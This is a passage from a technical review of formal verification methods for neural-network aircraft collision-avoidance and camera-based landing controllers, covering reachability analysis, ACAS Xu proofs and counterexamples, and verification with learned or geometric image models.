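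Each query fixed the distance, relative speed, intruder bearing and goal angle, and tied one of the two remaining distances to the other, so only three inputs could vary independently. This makes the queries easy to solve, but a proof would also have to cover the values between the fixed ones.

The check also starts at the boundary and doesn't account for how the aircraft got there. The network might steer well enough beforehand that the inputs Marabou found never occur. Genin, Papusha and colleagues faced the same question in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, with another small avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. Of 185,000 critical cells (small regions of the state space), they proved about 21,400 safe and found counterexamples in more than 90 percent of the rest. However, only 9.9 percent of random encounters entered a critical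 cell.

That figure is somewhat reassuring, but 9.9 percent is still a lot of encounters, and random encounters may not resemble real traffic. Liu and colleagues' explanation for the violations has a similar weakness. If the simulator rarely produced these situations, they may also be rare in flight, but only if real encounters resemble simulated ones, and it is not unusual for two aircraft to fly side by side in the same direction.

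Liu and colleagues suggest combining the check with reachable sets to find out whether a violation can occur, so that each violation comes with a flight leading to it. For vertical advice, Julian and colleagues use a rule that accounts for whether a later manoeuvre could still avoid the intruder. A similar rule for turns would distinguish a six-metre lapse from an error that the ownship could not correct in time.

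### What the flight test showed

Boeing demonstrated the avoidance system in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington state, using a Cessna Caravan and a second aircraft as the intruder. Liu and colleagues write that the network they analysed had flown in a controlled experiment with two aircraft, but that Marabou still found conditions that trigger unexpected and potentially unsafe actions.

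The Caravan's onboard software used the network to fly a simulated aircraft, recorded the path, and gave it to the existing flight controller as 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart. Calculating the plan took less than 60 milliseconds. Osipychev and colleagues found that connecting the network's output directly to the aircraft's controller was unreliable and caused oscillations, partly because a network that earns high rewards does not necessarily act smoothly. The sudden reversal that Marabou found in the robustness check is consistent with this.

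The demonstration provided useful evidence about the system around the network. The software had to receive the intruder's ADS-B position, convert it to the network's inputs, and produce a path that a real Caravan could follow. A verifier that examines only the network would not detect a mix-up between coordinate systems or a planned turn too tight for the aircraft.

The flights were much weaker evidence about the network's decisions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) notes that even simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all encounters, because they evaluate only a finite number, and flight tests cover far fewer. Even 100 independent, random encounters without a failure would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Demonstration encounters are not random, because the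 team has to arrange them in advance.

Cofer's *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* says that the demonstration also relied on run-time assurance to guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour, and the team tested this protection by flying a deliberately defective network. A safe flight could therefore mean either that the network planned well or that the monitor had switched to a backup planner, and only records of which plan the aircraft followed could show which had happened.

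Planning ahead makes the network's mistakes easier to catch, because a bad turn appears in the proposed path before the aircraft flies it. But the plan covers 400 seconds and assumes that the intruder will not change course. An aircraft in a traffic pattern could turn several times in that period, so near an airport the software would have to replan often, and a path the monitor approved might not stay safe for long.

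## Verifying aircraft, traffic and controller together over time

A network can give advice that suits the aircraft's positions at every moment and still bring two aircraft together. Julian describes how this can happen in VerticalCAS, a simplified research system that tells pilots to climb or descend. An intruder is just above the ownship, so the network advises a descent. The pilot takes a few seconds to respond and, still following an earlier instruction to climb, rises above the intruder. The network then changes its advice to a climb, just as the pilot begins to descend. This cycle repeats, so the ownship keeps crossing the intruder's altitude.

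This fault arises from a sequence of decisions, so checking each decision separately cannot reveal it. Closed-loop verification computes where whole sets of flights can go as the network, the aircraft and the traffic interact.

### The reachability loop

The reachable set contains every state that the aircraft and traffic can enter from given starting states. A tool calculates it one decision at a time:

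1. Take a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over that set to find which commands it could give.
3. For each of those commands, calculate where the ownship and intruder could be at the next decision.
4. Check the new set for collisions, then repeat the process from there.

Suppose a Caravan is on a 3-degree approach to a point where a service road crosses the runway, and a vehicle is driving towards the same point. The aircraft flies at a constant speed between 39 and 41 metres per second, and the vehicle drives at a constant speed between 4 and 6 metres per second. The assistant makes a decision every five seconds. All the numbers, including the network's outputs, are invented.

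| Time | Aircraft's distance to crossing | Aircraft's height | Vehicle's distance to runway | Possible commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 800–820 m | 42–43 m | 100–110 m | Continue |
| 5 s | 595–625 m | 31–33 m | 70–90 m | Continue or go around |
| 10 s, after continuing | 390–430 m | 20–23 m | 40–70 m | Not yet calculated |
| 10 s, after a go-around command | 390–430 m | 20–58 m | 40–70 m | None needed |

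At the start, the verifier finds that the network's final sum g is between 0.2 and 0.8 across the whole set. The go-around limit is ln 3, about 1.10, so the assistant continues from every state in the set. At the second decision, the bounds on g are 0.9 and 1.6, which lie on either side of the limit. The assistant might give either command, so the tool has to follow both.

Five seconds after a go-around command, an aircraft whose pilot reacted at once and climbed at 5 metres per second could be at 58 metres. If the pilot takes the full five seconds to react, the aircraft would still be descending and could be as low as 20 metres. No collision has occurred by this point in either case. But an aircraft that continued its approach is about 10 seconds from the crossing, and the fastest vehicle could reach the runway in 7 seconds, so the tool has to calculate at least one more step.

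### Star sets and over-approximation

At the second decision in this example, the vehicle can be 70 metres from the runway only if it started at 100 metres and drove at 6 metres per second. A box with separate ranges for distance and speed also includes the combination of 70 metres and 4 metres per second. That combination cannot occur, but it can still cause a false alarm.

A star set preserves the connection between distance and speed. It describes each state as

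x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, v₁ to vₘ are direction vectors, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ satisfy a list of linear constraints. The vehicle's starting distance and speed are

(105, 5) + α₁(5, 0) + α₂(0, 1), with α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1

and five seconds later they are

(80, 5) + α₁(5, 0) + α₂(−5, 1)

A distance of 70 now requires α₁ = −1 and α₂ = 1, which makes the speed 6, so the impossible vehicle is gone.

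Linear motion changes only the centre and the vectors, so the tool can calculate it exactly. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the tool splits the star in two by adding a constraint to each half, and sets the unit's output to zero in the half where the input is negative. This is also exact, but the number of stars can double at every such unit. Tools therefore often use a slightly larger set that is easier to calculate. They do the same for curved flight paths, which a star cannot represent exactly.

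A set that is larger than necessary still proves safety if it contains every real flight and no collision. But each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. If every step made the set 5 percent wider than necessary, after 120 steps, or two minutes of one-second decisions, it would be about 350 times as wide as necessary.

Splitting the set into smaller pieces limits this growth but gives the tool more sets to track. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied two star-set tools, NNV and nnenum, to encounters between aircraft. When an intruder approached from behind and the ownship's position was uncertain in both directions, NNV split its sets so many times that it ran out of memory, and the researchers had to drop the uncertainty in one direction.

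In the later study, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, NNV covered much larger starting areas, which it first divided into pieces. In both studies, NNV recorded which advice led to which set, so it did not combine every set with every piece of advice. In a ten-step example, this reduced the number of sets from 781,250 to 512. NNV still averaged about 39 hours per encounter, compared with 172 seconds for nnenum, which splits sets only when necessary and uses a simpler approximation of the aircraft's motion.

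### Flights with no time limit

A tool that calculates a fixed number of steps usually proves nothing about later steps. Julian divided the possible states into cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach. If one step reaches exactly the same cells as the step before, no later step can reach a new one, and the proof holds for all time. For HorizontalCAS, a research system similar to ACAS Xu that gives turning advice, the set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after the aircraft lost vertical separation, with the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart horizontally. The analysis used 74.1 million cells, and bounding the networks' advice took 227 processor-hours.

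Verification with no time limit, though, is undecidable in general. A simple piecewise-linear rule, applied repeatedly, can imitate any computer program by using the digits of its state as memory. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a system ever reaches a collision could also determine whether any program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. The curved motion of real aircraft does not make the problem easier.

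A tool can still settle a particular case, as Julian's result shows, but a developer cannot know in advance that the loop will end with an answer. If the number of steps is limited and motion between decisions is linear, an answer is always possible in principle, because the network has only finitely many combinations of on and off units.

### Working backwards from a collision

Most flights never come near a collision, so a forward search spends much of its time on harmless flights. A backward search starts from the collisions and works back to find how the aircraft could have reached them.

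Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backwards through the ACAS Xu networks. They divided all the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, with no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set and each piece of advice, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones where the networks would have given that advice. They repeated these steps until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision.

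There are infinitely many earlier states, so Bak and Tran rounded them before running the networks, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With this rounding, or quantisation, a network of any size or design can be checked by running it on a finite list of inputs, which is much easier than verifying it directly. The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs in the same way, though a developer could choose to fly that system. A collision found with rounding may not happen without it, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks and used finer rounding if it did not recur.

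They usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one, the ownship was already moving clear of an intruder coming from behind, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's bearing passed from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

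Random testing rarely finds such cases. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, 1.5 million random simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions, so a developer would need to run about 20 million to expect one.

### Why the ACAS Xu verdicts differ

Two other studies had found ACAS Xu or a similar system safe. Their assumptions differ in several ways:

| | Julian | *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* | Bak and Tran |
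|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 smaller ones (HorizontalCAS) | 5 of the 45 for ACAS Xu | All 45 for ACAS Xu |
| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | One value per encounter | 100–1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 185 ft/s | One value per encounter | 0–1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's path | Straight | Straight | Straight |
| Starting positions | Anywhere, 80 seconds before loss of vertical separation; later, only at the edge of sensor range | An area of 10,000 by 400 ft in each of ten encounters | Anywhere beyond 60,760 ft |
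| Sensing | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Verdict | Safe | Safe in all ten | Unsafe |

Differences in speed explain most of the disagreement, since all three verdicts assume that the intruder flies straight and that measurements are exact. When Bak and Tran repeated their analysis with Julian's two speeds, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute. Julian's ownship is slightly faster than the intruder, and he could not prove safety when the speeds were equal. An intruder that can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship can chase it into a collision.

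The ten encounters also happen to exclude the most dangerous speeds. In 150 million random simulations at a single altitude, every collision that Bak and Tran found involved an intruder flying faster than 927 feet per second and an ownship flying slower than 453. (Their text describes these as slow intruders and fast ownships, but their averages show the reverse.) None of the ten encounters has that combination, and the closest has an intruder at 900 feet per second behind an ownship at 463. The proofs are valid for the ten encounters, but ten successes chosen this way are weak evidence about other encounters.

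Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownships flying at 1,000 feet per second (about 590 knots) or more, which is far faster than anything in a traffic pattern. They found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. The proof would therefore need an extra margin to cover continuous flight. The collisions they found don't depend on this margin.

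Relaxing the other assumptions makes safety harder to prove. Julian's original HorizontalCAS proof failed when the aircraft could deviate even slightly from their assumed turn rates. He retrained the networks to give advice more readily, and could then prove safety with the intruder turning at up to 0.2 degrees per second. An ordinary turn in the traffic pattern is closer to 3 degrees per second. With position errors of up to 5 percent of the distance, bounding the networks took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed because the networks could keep switching their advice between left and right.

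In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters with random speeds, headings and distances. About 0.0008 percent ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 percent when it turned steadily. The straight-flight figure represents only about eight collisions, so the ratio between the two rates is uncertain, but it is probably at least 20 to 1. A proof that assumes straight flight is therefore of little use for an airport where every aircraft in the pattern turns several times before landing.

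### Checking only the decisions that settle safety

Genin and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, avoided following flights through time. They sorted all possible states into four groups:

- **Safeable:** the ownship can still avoid the intruder at the next step, whatever it does now.
- **Critical:** it can still avoid the intruder at the next step, but only if it chooses correctly now.
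- **Unsafe:** no choice now guarantees that it can avoid the intruder at the next step.
- **Fail:** a collision is happening or unavoidable.

If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, the next state is always safeable or critical, so the ownship never becomes unsafe. Checking single decisions then proves safety for flights of any length. The proof holds even if an intruder is trying to hit the ownship, provided the ownship can manoeuvre harder than the intruder. In the Johns Hopkins model, it could accelerate vertically a third harder.

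The 185,000 critical cells were less than 1 percent of the model's 23.2 million cells, which made the problem small enough for a solver to handle.

The same idea shows which decisions the landing assistant must get right. Suppose the pilot takes five seconds to react to a go-around command, the aircraft then climbs at 5 metres per second, and it must cross the service road at a height of at least 15 metres. At 40 metres per second, it needs the command at least 285 metres before the crossing. It covers 200 metres between decisions, so a decision is critical if the aircraft is between 285 and 485 metres away and a vehicle could be on the runway when it arrives. In the earlier example, an aircraft that continued twice was 390 to 430 metres away at the third decision, so the network must get that decision right because the next one would come too late.

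The difficult part is finding the boundaries of the critical region, which required only three variables in the Johns Hopkins model. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer took the boundaries from existing work instead. Other researchers had already proved that a set of rules for vertical avoidance is safe for unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues checked whether the networks followed those rules in every state where the guarantee applies.

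Against an intruder in level flight, the networks passed verification when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. They failed for the other six kinds of previous advice tested. In one case, a network that had advised a climb switched to advising a descent, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

These failures are consistent with Julian's proof that VerticalCAS is safe, because Teuber and colleagues tested larger networks and started from every state in which a collision was still avoidable. Julian's proof starts when the system first gives advice, so it leaves out states that the networks' earlier advice would prevent. The stricter test by Teuber and colleagues is more useful for an assistant that a pilot might switch on halfway through an approach.

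### What the newest tools can handle

The best recent comparison is an annual competition for closed-loop tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 problems using the same hardware. Five of the problems show the range:

| Problem | Size | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 9 networks of 100 hidden units | 10 | CORA and CROWN-Reach settled every case in under 0.4 seconds |
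| Airplane | 12 state variables | 20 | Three tools found a violation in 2 to 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 state variables, 192 hidden units | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach gave no answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 state variables, 512 hidden units | 40 | No tool settled it |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 state variables | 500 | CORA proved it in 227 seconds, but only for a smaller starting set |

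The tools' fast times on VerticalCAS are for a very small problem. The intruder's initial relative altitude varies by only 4 feet, and the ownship has one of four exact vertical speeds. The pilot may respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations, but the tools considered only one, either the middle value or the one that brought the aircraft closer at that step. The problem also counts any vertical distance under 100 feet as a violation, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

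Tools that verify a network together with the system it controls have improved more slowly than tools that check networks alone. The competition used the same 12 problems as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved cases hardly changed. The main improvement was in speed; JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons.

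Boeing's landing assistant, with eight inputs and 256 hidden units, would fit comfortably within these limits. The number of decisions is a bigger problem. A five-minute circuit after a go-around would involve 300 decisions if the assistant made one every second, and the pole-balancing problem shows how hard it can be to keep the sets small for that long.

### What a full proof of the landing assistant would need

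Kouvaros and colleagues ended their analysis when a landing was rejected, but a closed-loop proof must also cover what the aircraft does next. The model would need the aircraft's height, which the network does not receive, as well as its climb performance at different weights and the time it takes to stop descending. If other aircraft are in the pattern, the proof must also follow the ownship through the climb and around to its next approach.

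Pilot delay also adds to the state, because the tool must track which commands the pilot may still be following. With two commands, one decision per second and a five-second delay, each set of positions has 2⁵ = 32 possible command histories. Julian used this method for VerticalCAS with a three-second delay and found that a collision might be possible. The proof succeeded only after he added a rule that blocked a second reversal of advice.

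Boeing's assistant scores intruders one at a time, so an extra vehicle can never cancel a go-around. This makes part of the proof easier. If a developer proved that the assistant rejects the landing in time for every possible path of a single vehicle, the result would also hold for several vehicles, as long as those paths included swerves to avoid other vehicles and an earlier go-around was also safe.

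That argument fails for other aircraft, because a climb that clears a truck may lead into an aircraft overhead. The ownship may also have to let one intruder come closer while it avoids another. Julian tested how long HorizontalCAS could safely ignore an intruder. He could prove safety if the ownship started to respond 24 seconds before a straight path would bring it within 2,000 feet of the intruder, but not if it started 20 seconds before. A developer could use a limit like this to decide how much traffic the assistant can handle, but would have to recalculate it for the short distances around an airport.

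The proof must also show that the aircraft eventually lands. On an approach where the runway stays clear, the entire reachable set has to end up inside the set of safe landings before a deadline.

This requirement conflicts with a cautious model of traffic. Suppose the model allows a parked vehicle to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Any vehicle parked within 25 metres of the runway could then reach it in the five seconds between decisions, before the assistant could respond. To rule out every collision, the assistant would have to reject every landing with a vehicle parked there. The developer could instead assume that drivers wait behind a marked line until the aircraft has passed, but then the proof would not cover a driver who ignores the line.

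## Verifying controllers that see the runway through a camera

A camera could guide an aircraft to a small airport that has no landing equipment. An instrument landing system needs radio transmitters beside the runway. GPS guidance doesn't, but the aircraft must receive the signal and carry correct runway coordinates. A camera uses the runway's visible edges and paint, so it can also act as an independent check on GPS.

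Camera-based controllers are much harder to verify than the networks in earlier sections. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than 3 million numbers, whereas Boeing's landing assistant has eight inputs. It is also unclear which inputs to check, because almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise, and no equation gives the image for each aircraft position. A closed-loop proof needs a way to determine the image from the aircraft's position, because each command moves the aircraft and so changes the next image.

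### A camera made of ReLUs

Santa Cruz and Shoukry modelled the camera as a ReLU network, so that an ordinary verifier could analyse camera and controller as one function. To do this, they reduced the scene to a runway of two parallel lines, 40 metres apart and 3 kilometres long, on an empty background. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second and is always lined up with the runway. The controller sets how fast the nose rises or falls ten times a second.

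A ReLU network cannot represent perspective exactly because perspective involves division. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance from the image's centre proportional to X/Z. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore described the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of by distance, height and pitch. The division then happens outside the network, in the conversion between the two descriptions.

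The camera network still has to work out which pixels each line passes through, so it tests whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two segments cross when the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The network calculates a number for each end that is positive on one side and negative on the other. Two such numbers, a and b, have the same sign exactly when

|a + b| = |a| + |b|

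For 3 and 5, both sides of the equation equal 8. For 3 and −5, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. Since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), ReLUs can compute the whole test, with weights calculated from geometry instead of learned. The test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 34,816 for the full image, while the trained controller has only 256 hidden units.

To follow the aircraft over time, the researchers divided its possible states into 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide in three image coordinates. From the centre of each cube, they calculated where the aircraft would go next, then added a margin for the other states in the cube. The margin depends on how much the controller's command can vary within a cube. They raised the permitted variation in steps, each taking 2,000 to 7,000 seconds, and settled on a limit of 1.1. The verifier PeregriNN then checked that the command stays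 within 1.1 of its value at the centre of a cube, which took 76 seconds per cube on average. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours.

The controller satisfied the property, but this guarantees much less than a safe landing. The property forbids one unsafe region, given as an aircraft 800 metres from the runway, 200 metres high and pitched at 1 radian (57 degrees). The model checker covered 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. The command is a pitch rate in radians per second, so a variation of 1.1 is 63 degrees per second, far more than a normal landing requires.

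The proof also assumes that a real image reduces to exactly the pixels on two lines, and the scene contains no vehicles. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model leaves out image noise and requires more computation as the number of pixels grows. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the same construction would need about 143 million ReLUs.

### Learned image generators

Real images also contain grass, shadows and worn paint, which nobody can describe exactly with geometry, but a generator can learn to imitate them from examples. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how Sydney Katz and colleagues used such a generator to study an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. Software shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and a small network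 estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A fixed rule then steers the aircraft back towards the centreline, and it must stay within 10 metres of that line.

Katz's team trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network trained to distinguish them from the originals. The generator here takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences between images from the same place. Joining it to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. To keep verification practical, the team trained a smaller generator, with 232,000 weights, to reproduce the output of the original, which had 2.76 million. They then divided the starting positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. No controller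 could keep the aircraft on the runway from every cell, because an aircraft that starts at the edge and points outward will leave the runway whatever the controller does.

The two extra numbers have no direct physical meaning, so an assessor cannot tell whether a proof that covers all their values covers a low sun or a wet runway. In 2025, Geng and colleagues instead used a deterministic world model, a network that learns to produce one image for each state. This is easier to verify, but the proof covers only one appearance of the scene from each position.

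Akinwande and colleagues let physical quantities such as lighting change the image's appearance, each within a stated range. The aircraft's position determines the shapes in the image, and the physical quantities only rescale and shift the values in each channel. On taxiing images not used in training, their smallest model, with 50,000 weights, had a typical pixel error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for the 2.76-million-weight GAN.

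They did not use the new model to verify the taxiing controller. Their proofs concern a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. They divided its starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked nearly 12 seconds of driving from each:

| Generator | Image | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 32 × 32, grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
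| World model | 32 × 32, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The result in the first row clearly improves on an earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak, which left 3,868 cells undecided with the same GAN. The undecided cells in the second row include 1,822 that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed.

In about 32 percent of the starting states, the car would hit the obstacle even if it braked fully from the first moment, so the collisions do not mean that the controller fails a third of the time. Starting distances go up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the car can slow by at most 7.93 metres per second squared.

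The colour result also required a simpler vision network. The original has 1.73 million weights and an average distance error of 0.17 metres, while the substitute has 98,000 weights and an average error of 0.38 metres. Within 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 10 cells safe with the original and 120 with the substitute. Developers of landing systems might face the same choice between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

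### From keypoints to position

Many camera-based systems use the image to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation, or pose, rather than steering directly from it. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement based on Daedalean's, in which one network finds the runway and a second stage locates keypoints such as its corners. A conventional calculation can then convert these keypoints into the pose. If developers can prove a limit on the pose error, they can verify the rest of the control system without modelling images.

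Errors in different keypoints can cancel or add up. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,024 pixels across sees a 45-metre-wide runway from 3 kilometres away. The runway is about 13 pixels wide in the image. If its left and right corners both shift one pixel to the right, the width stays the same, and so does a distance estimate based on it. If only the right corner shifts, the estimate falls by about 210 metres.

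Earlier verification work, including the 2023 study of keypoints for aircraft pose, checked each keypoint separately. Separate limits have to be strict enough to rule out the worst combination of errors, so they also reject many harmless combinations. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) sets a joint limit on all the errors and uses a mixed-integer program to search for a violation.

Their test images show an airplane parked at an airport, not a runway, but the step from keypoints to pose is similar. The network has about 657,000 weights, takes colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and locates 23 keypoints. Each check starts with one image and up to four copies, each with an object such as a person or vehicle pasted in, and covers every blend of them. These are the results with one object that does not overlap the airplane:

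| Permitted error in each angle; in position | No failure in 100 random blends | Proved with joint limits | Proved with separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The joint checks took 9 to 13 seconds per image on average. With four objects overlapping the airplane, the average at the loosest limit rose to 231 seconds, and the share of cases proved fell to 51.6 percent. An unproved case may still be safe, but few cases could be proved at the tighter tolerances a landing is more likely to need, since an error of 4 metres in height could be serious just before touchdown.

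The blends also include images that no camera would record. For example, a blend halfway between a scene with a person and the same scene without one shows a half-transparent person. The set may not include an image of the person standing two metres to the left. Blending suits changes in brightness much better, since these shift all pixels together, but Luo and Liu tested shifts of at most 2 steps on a scale of 255.

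In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) returned to the geometric camera, aiming to bound the pose error over a whole region of poses. They describe a flat target, such as a runway's threshold stripes and number, as a set of polygons and calculate which pixels fall inside them. They represent the runway markings with 19 polygons that have 76 corners in total. At 640 by 480 pixels, the camera network produces an image in about 31 milliseconds, even though its largest layer has 47 million units.

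A verifier would struggle with a network of that size, so the method tests the pose estimator on images from a grid of poses and extends the result to the poses in between. The theorem limits the error to

(δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε + L₂n

where ε is the largest error on the grid, η is the grid spacing, and δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ how fast the estimate changes with the image. The last term allows a real image to differ from the ideal one in up to n² pixels.

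This formula requires a finite L₁, but none exists. Every pixel is either black or white, so two different images differ by at least one whole pixel, however close together the poses are. If L₁ were finite, any two poses closer than 1/L₁ would have to give the same image. A chain of such small steps can connect any two poses, so the image would then be identical from every pose.

A developer could repair the argument by finding k, the largest number of pixels that can change between any pose and the nearest grid point. The limit would then be η + ε + L₂(√k + n), but someone would have to prove the value of k.

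Generating images for the grid is also slow, because a pose has six dimensions. Sampling ten values in each dimension requires a million images, which would take about 8.5 hours at 31 milliseconds each. Sampling twenty requires 64 million images and would take about 23 days.

### Small changes of viewpoint

Another approach starts with an existing image and calculates how it would change if the camera moved slightly. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the fact that two views of the same flat surface are related by an exact formula, called a homography. A point (x, y) in one image appears in the other at

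x′ = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / (h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃)

with a similar expression for y′. The coefficients follow from the camera's properties, its movement and its position relative to the surface.

As the camera moves, each pixel's brightness follows a curve. The method encloses this curve between straight lines and passes them to a modified version of Venus. It uses a limit on the curve's slope to prove that the whole curve stays between the lines. Suppose that brightness is 0.4 at one angle and 0.5 at an angle 0.1 degrees away, and that it can change by at most 2 per degree. Between those angles it cannot exceed (0.4 + 0.5)/2 + 2 × 0.1/2 = 0.55.

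Durand and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue or go around. They trained it on LARD, a public collection of runway images made mainly with Google Earth, along with some labelled footage of real landings. To make verification feasible, they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. In ordinary testing, the network missed 26 of 187 visible runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images without one.

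Durand and colleagues selected correctly classified images, and the method could certify only 16 percent of them when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and 1 percent when it rotated by up to 1 degree. They conclude that the network has limited robustness.

That conclusion is more convincing for rotation than for movement. With a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree rotation shifts the centre of a 32-pixel image by about half a pixel. A sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts a point 100 metres ahead by only about 0.03 pixels. That seems unlikely to alter the decision in most images, so many of the failed proofs may come from slack in the bounds. In their tests on standard benchmarks, Durand and colleagues used an error tolerance of 0.01 in pixel brightness. If they used the same value here, that tolerance alone could have prevented many proofs. Kouvaros and colleagues could not prove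 any of their 20 images stable when every pixel could change by 0.01.

Shrinking the images also changes the task. At that field of view, a 45-metre-wide runway is less than one pixel wide until the aircraft is within about 1.2 kilometres. Durand and colleagues left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels, which are the hardest to classify.

The proof for camera movement assumes that everything in view lies on one flat surface, which is closer to true for a runway than for the trees and buildings around it. This assumption isn't needed when the camera only rotates. In both cases, software has to make up values for the pixels that come into view at the edge of the image.

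### Does the generator match the world?

The main objection to these methods is that a proof over generated images applies to the real aircraft only as far as those images match what its camera will see. Every closed-loop proof has a similar weakness, because it relies on a model of how aircraft move. But engineers can measure how far an aircraft departs from its predicted path and add a margin in metres. It is much less clear how to set a margin for differences between images, such as a wet runway or a shadow across the threshold.

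Santa Cruz and Shoukry derive the camera model from geometry. They criticise learned models because researchers have checked them only on samples. A geometric model gives exact results for what it includes, but it needs accurate measurements, and Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres. A geometric model also leaves out most of what a camera records. When Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their 2026 model with real camera images of a traffic sign, the sign's corners were up to about 3 pixels out of place at a resolution of 640 by 480. If an outline 400 pixels long were off by that much all the way round, about 1,200 pixels would be wrong, and n in their error formula would have to be about 35.

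Supporters of learned generators can argue that their images look more realistic and that researchers can measure how closely they match real ones, but a low average error is weak support for a proof about every possible image. A generator could closely match thousands of test images and still never produce the one kind of glare that makes the controller fail. Akinwande and colleagues measured the match using simulated images rather than real ones, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

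LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. A runway detector trained only on X-Plane images worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average result, although that comparison did not include real photographs. Katz's taxiing generator also learned from X-Plane images, so the detector's poor results on other sources are a good reason to repeat the taxiing proofs with another source. They do not show that those proofs would fail there, because the generator had a different task.

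Starting from real photographs would avoid much of the problem, but each proof covers only views very close to one photograph. LARD 2.0 covers approaches from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway. Even if each proof covered 10 centimetres ahead of and behind the camera's position, a single straight path through that range would need 28,600 photographs. Other heights, angles and weather would need more.

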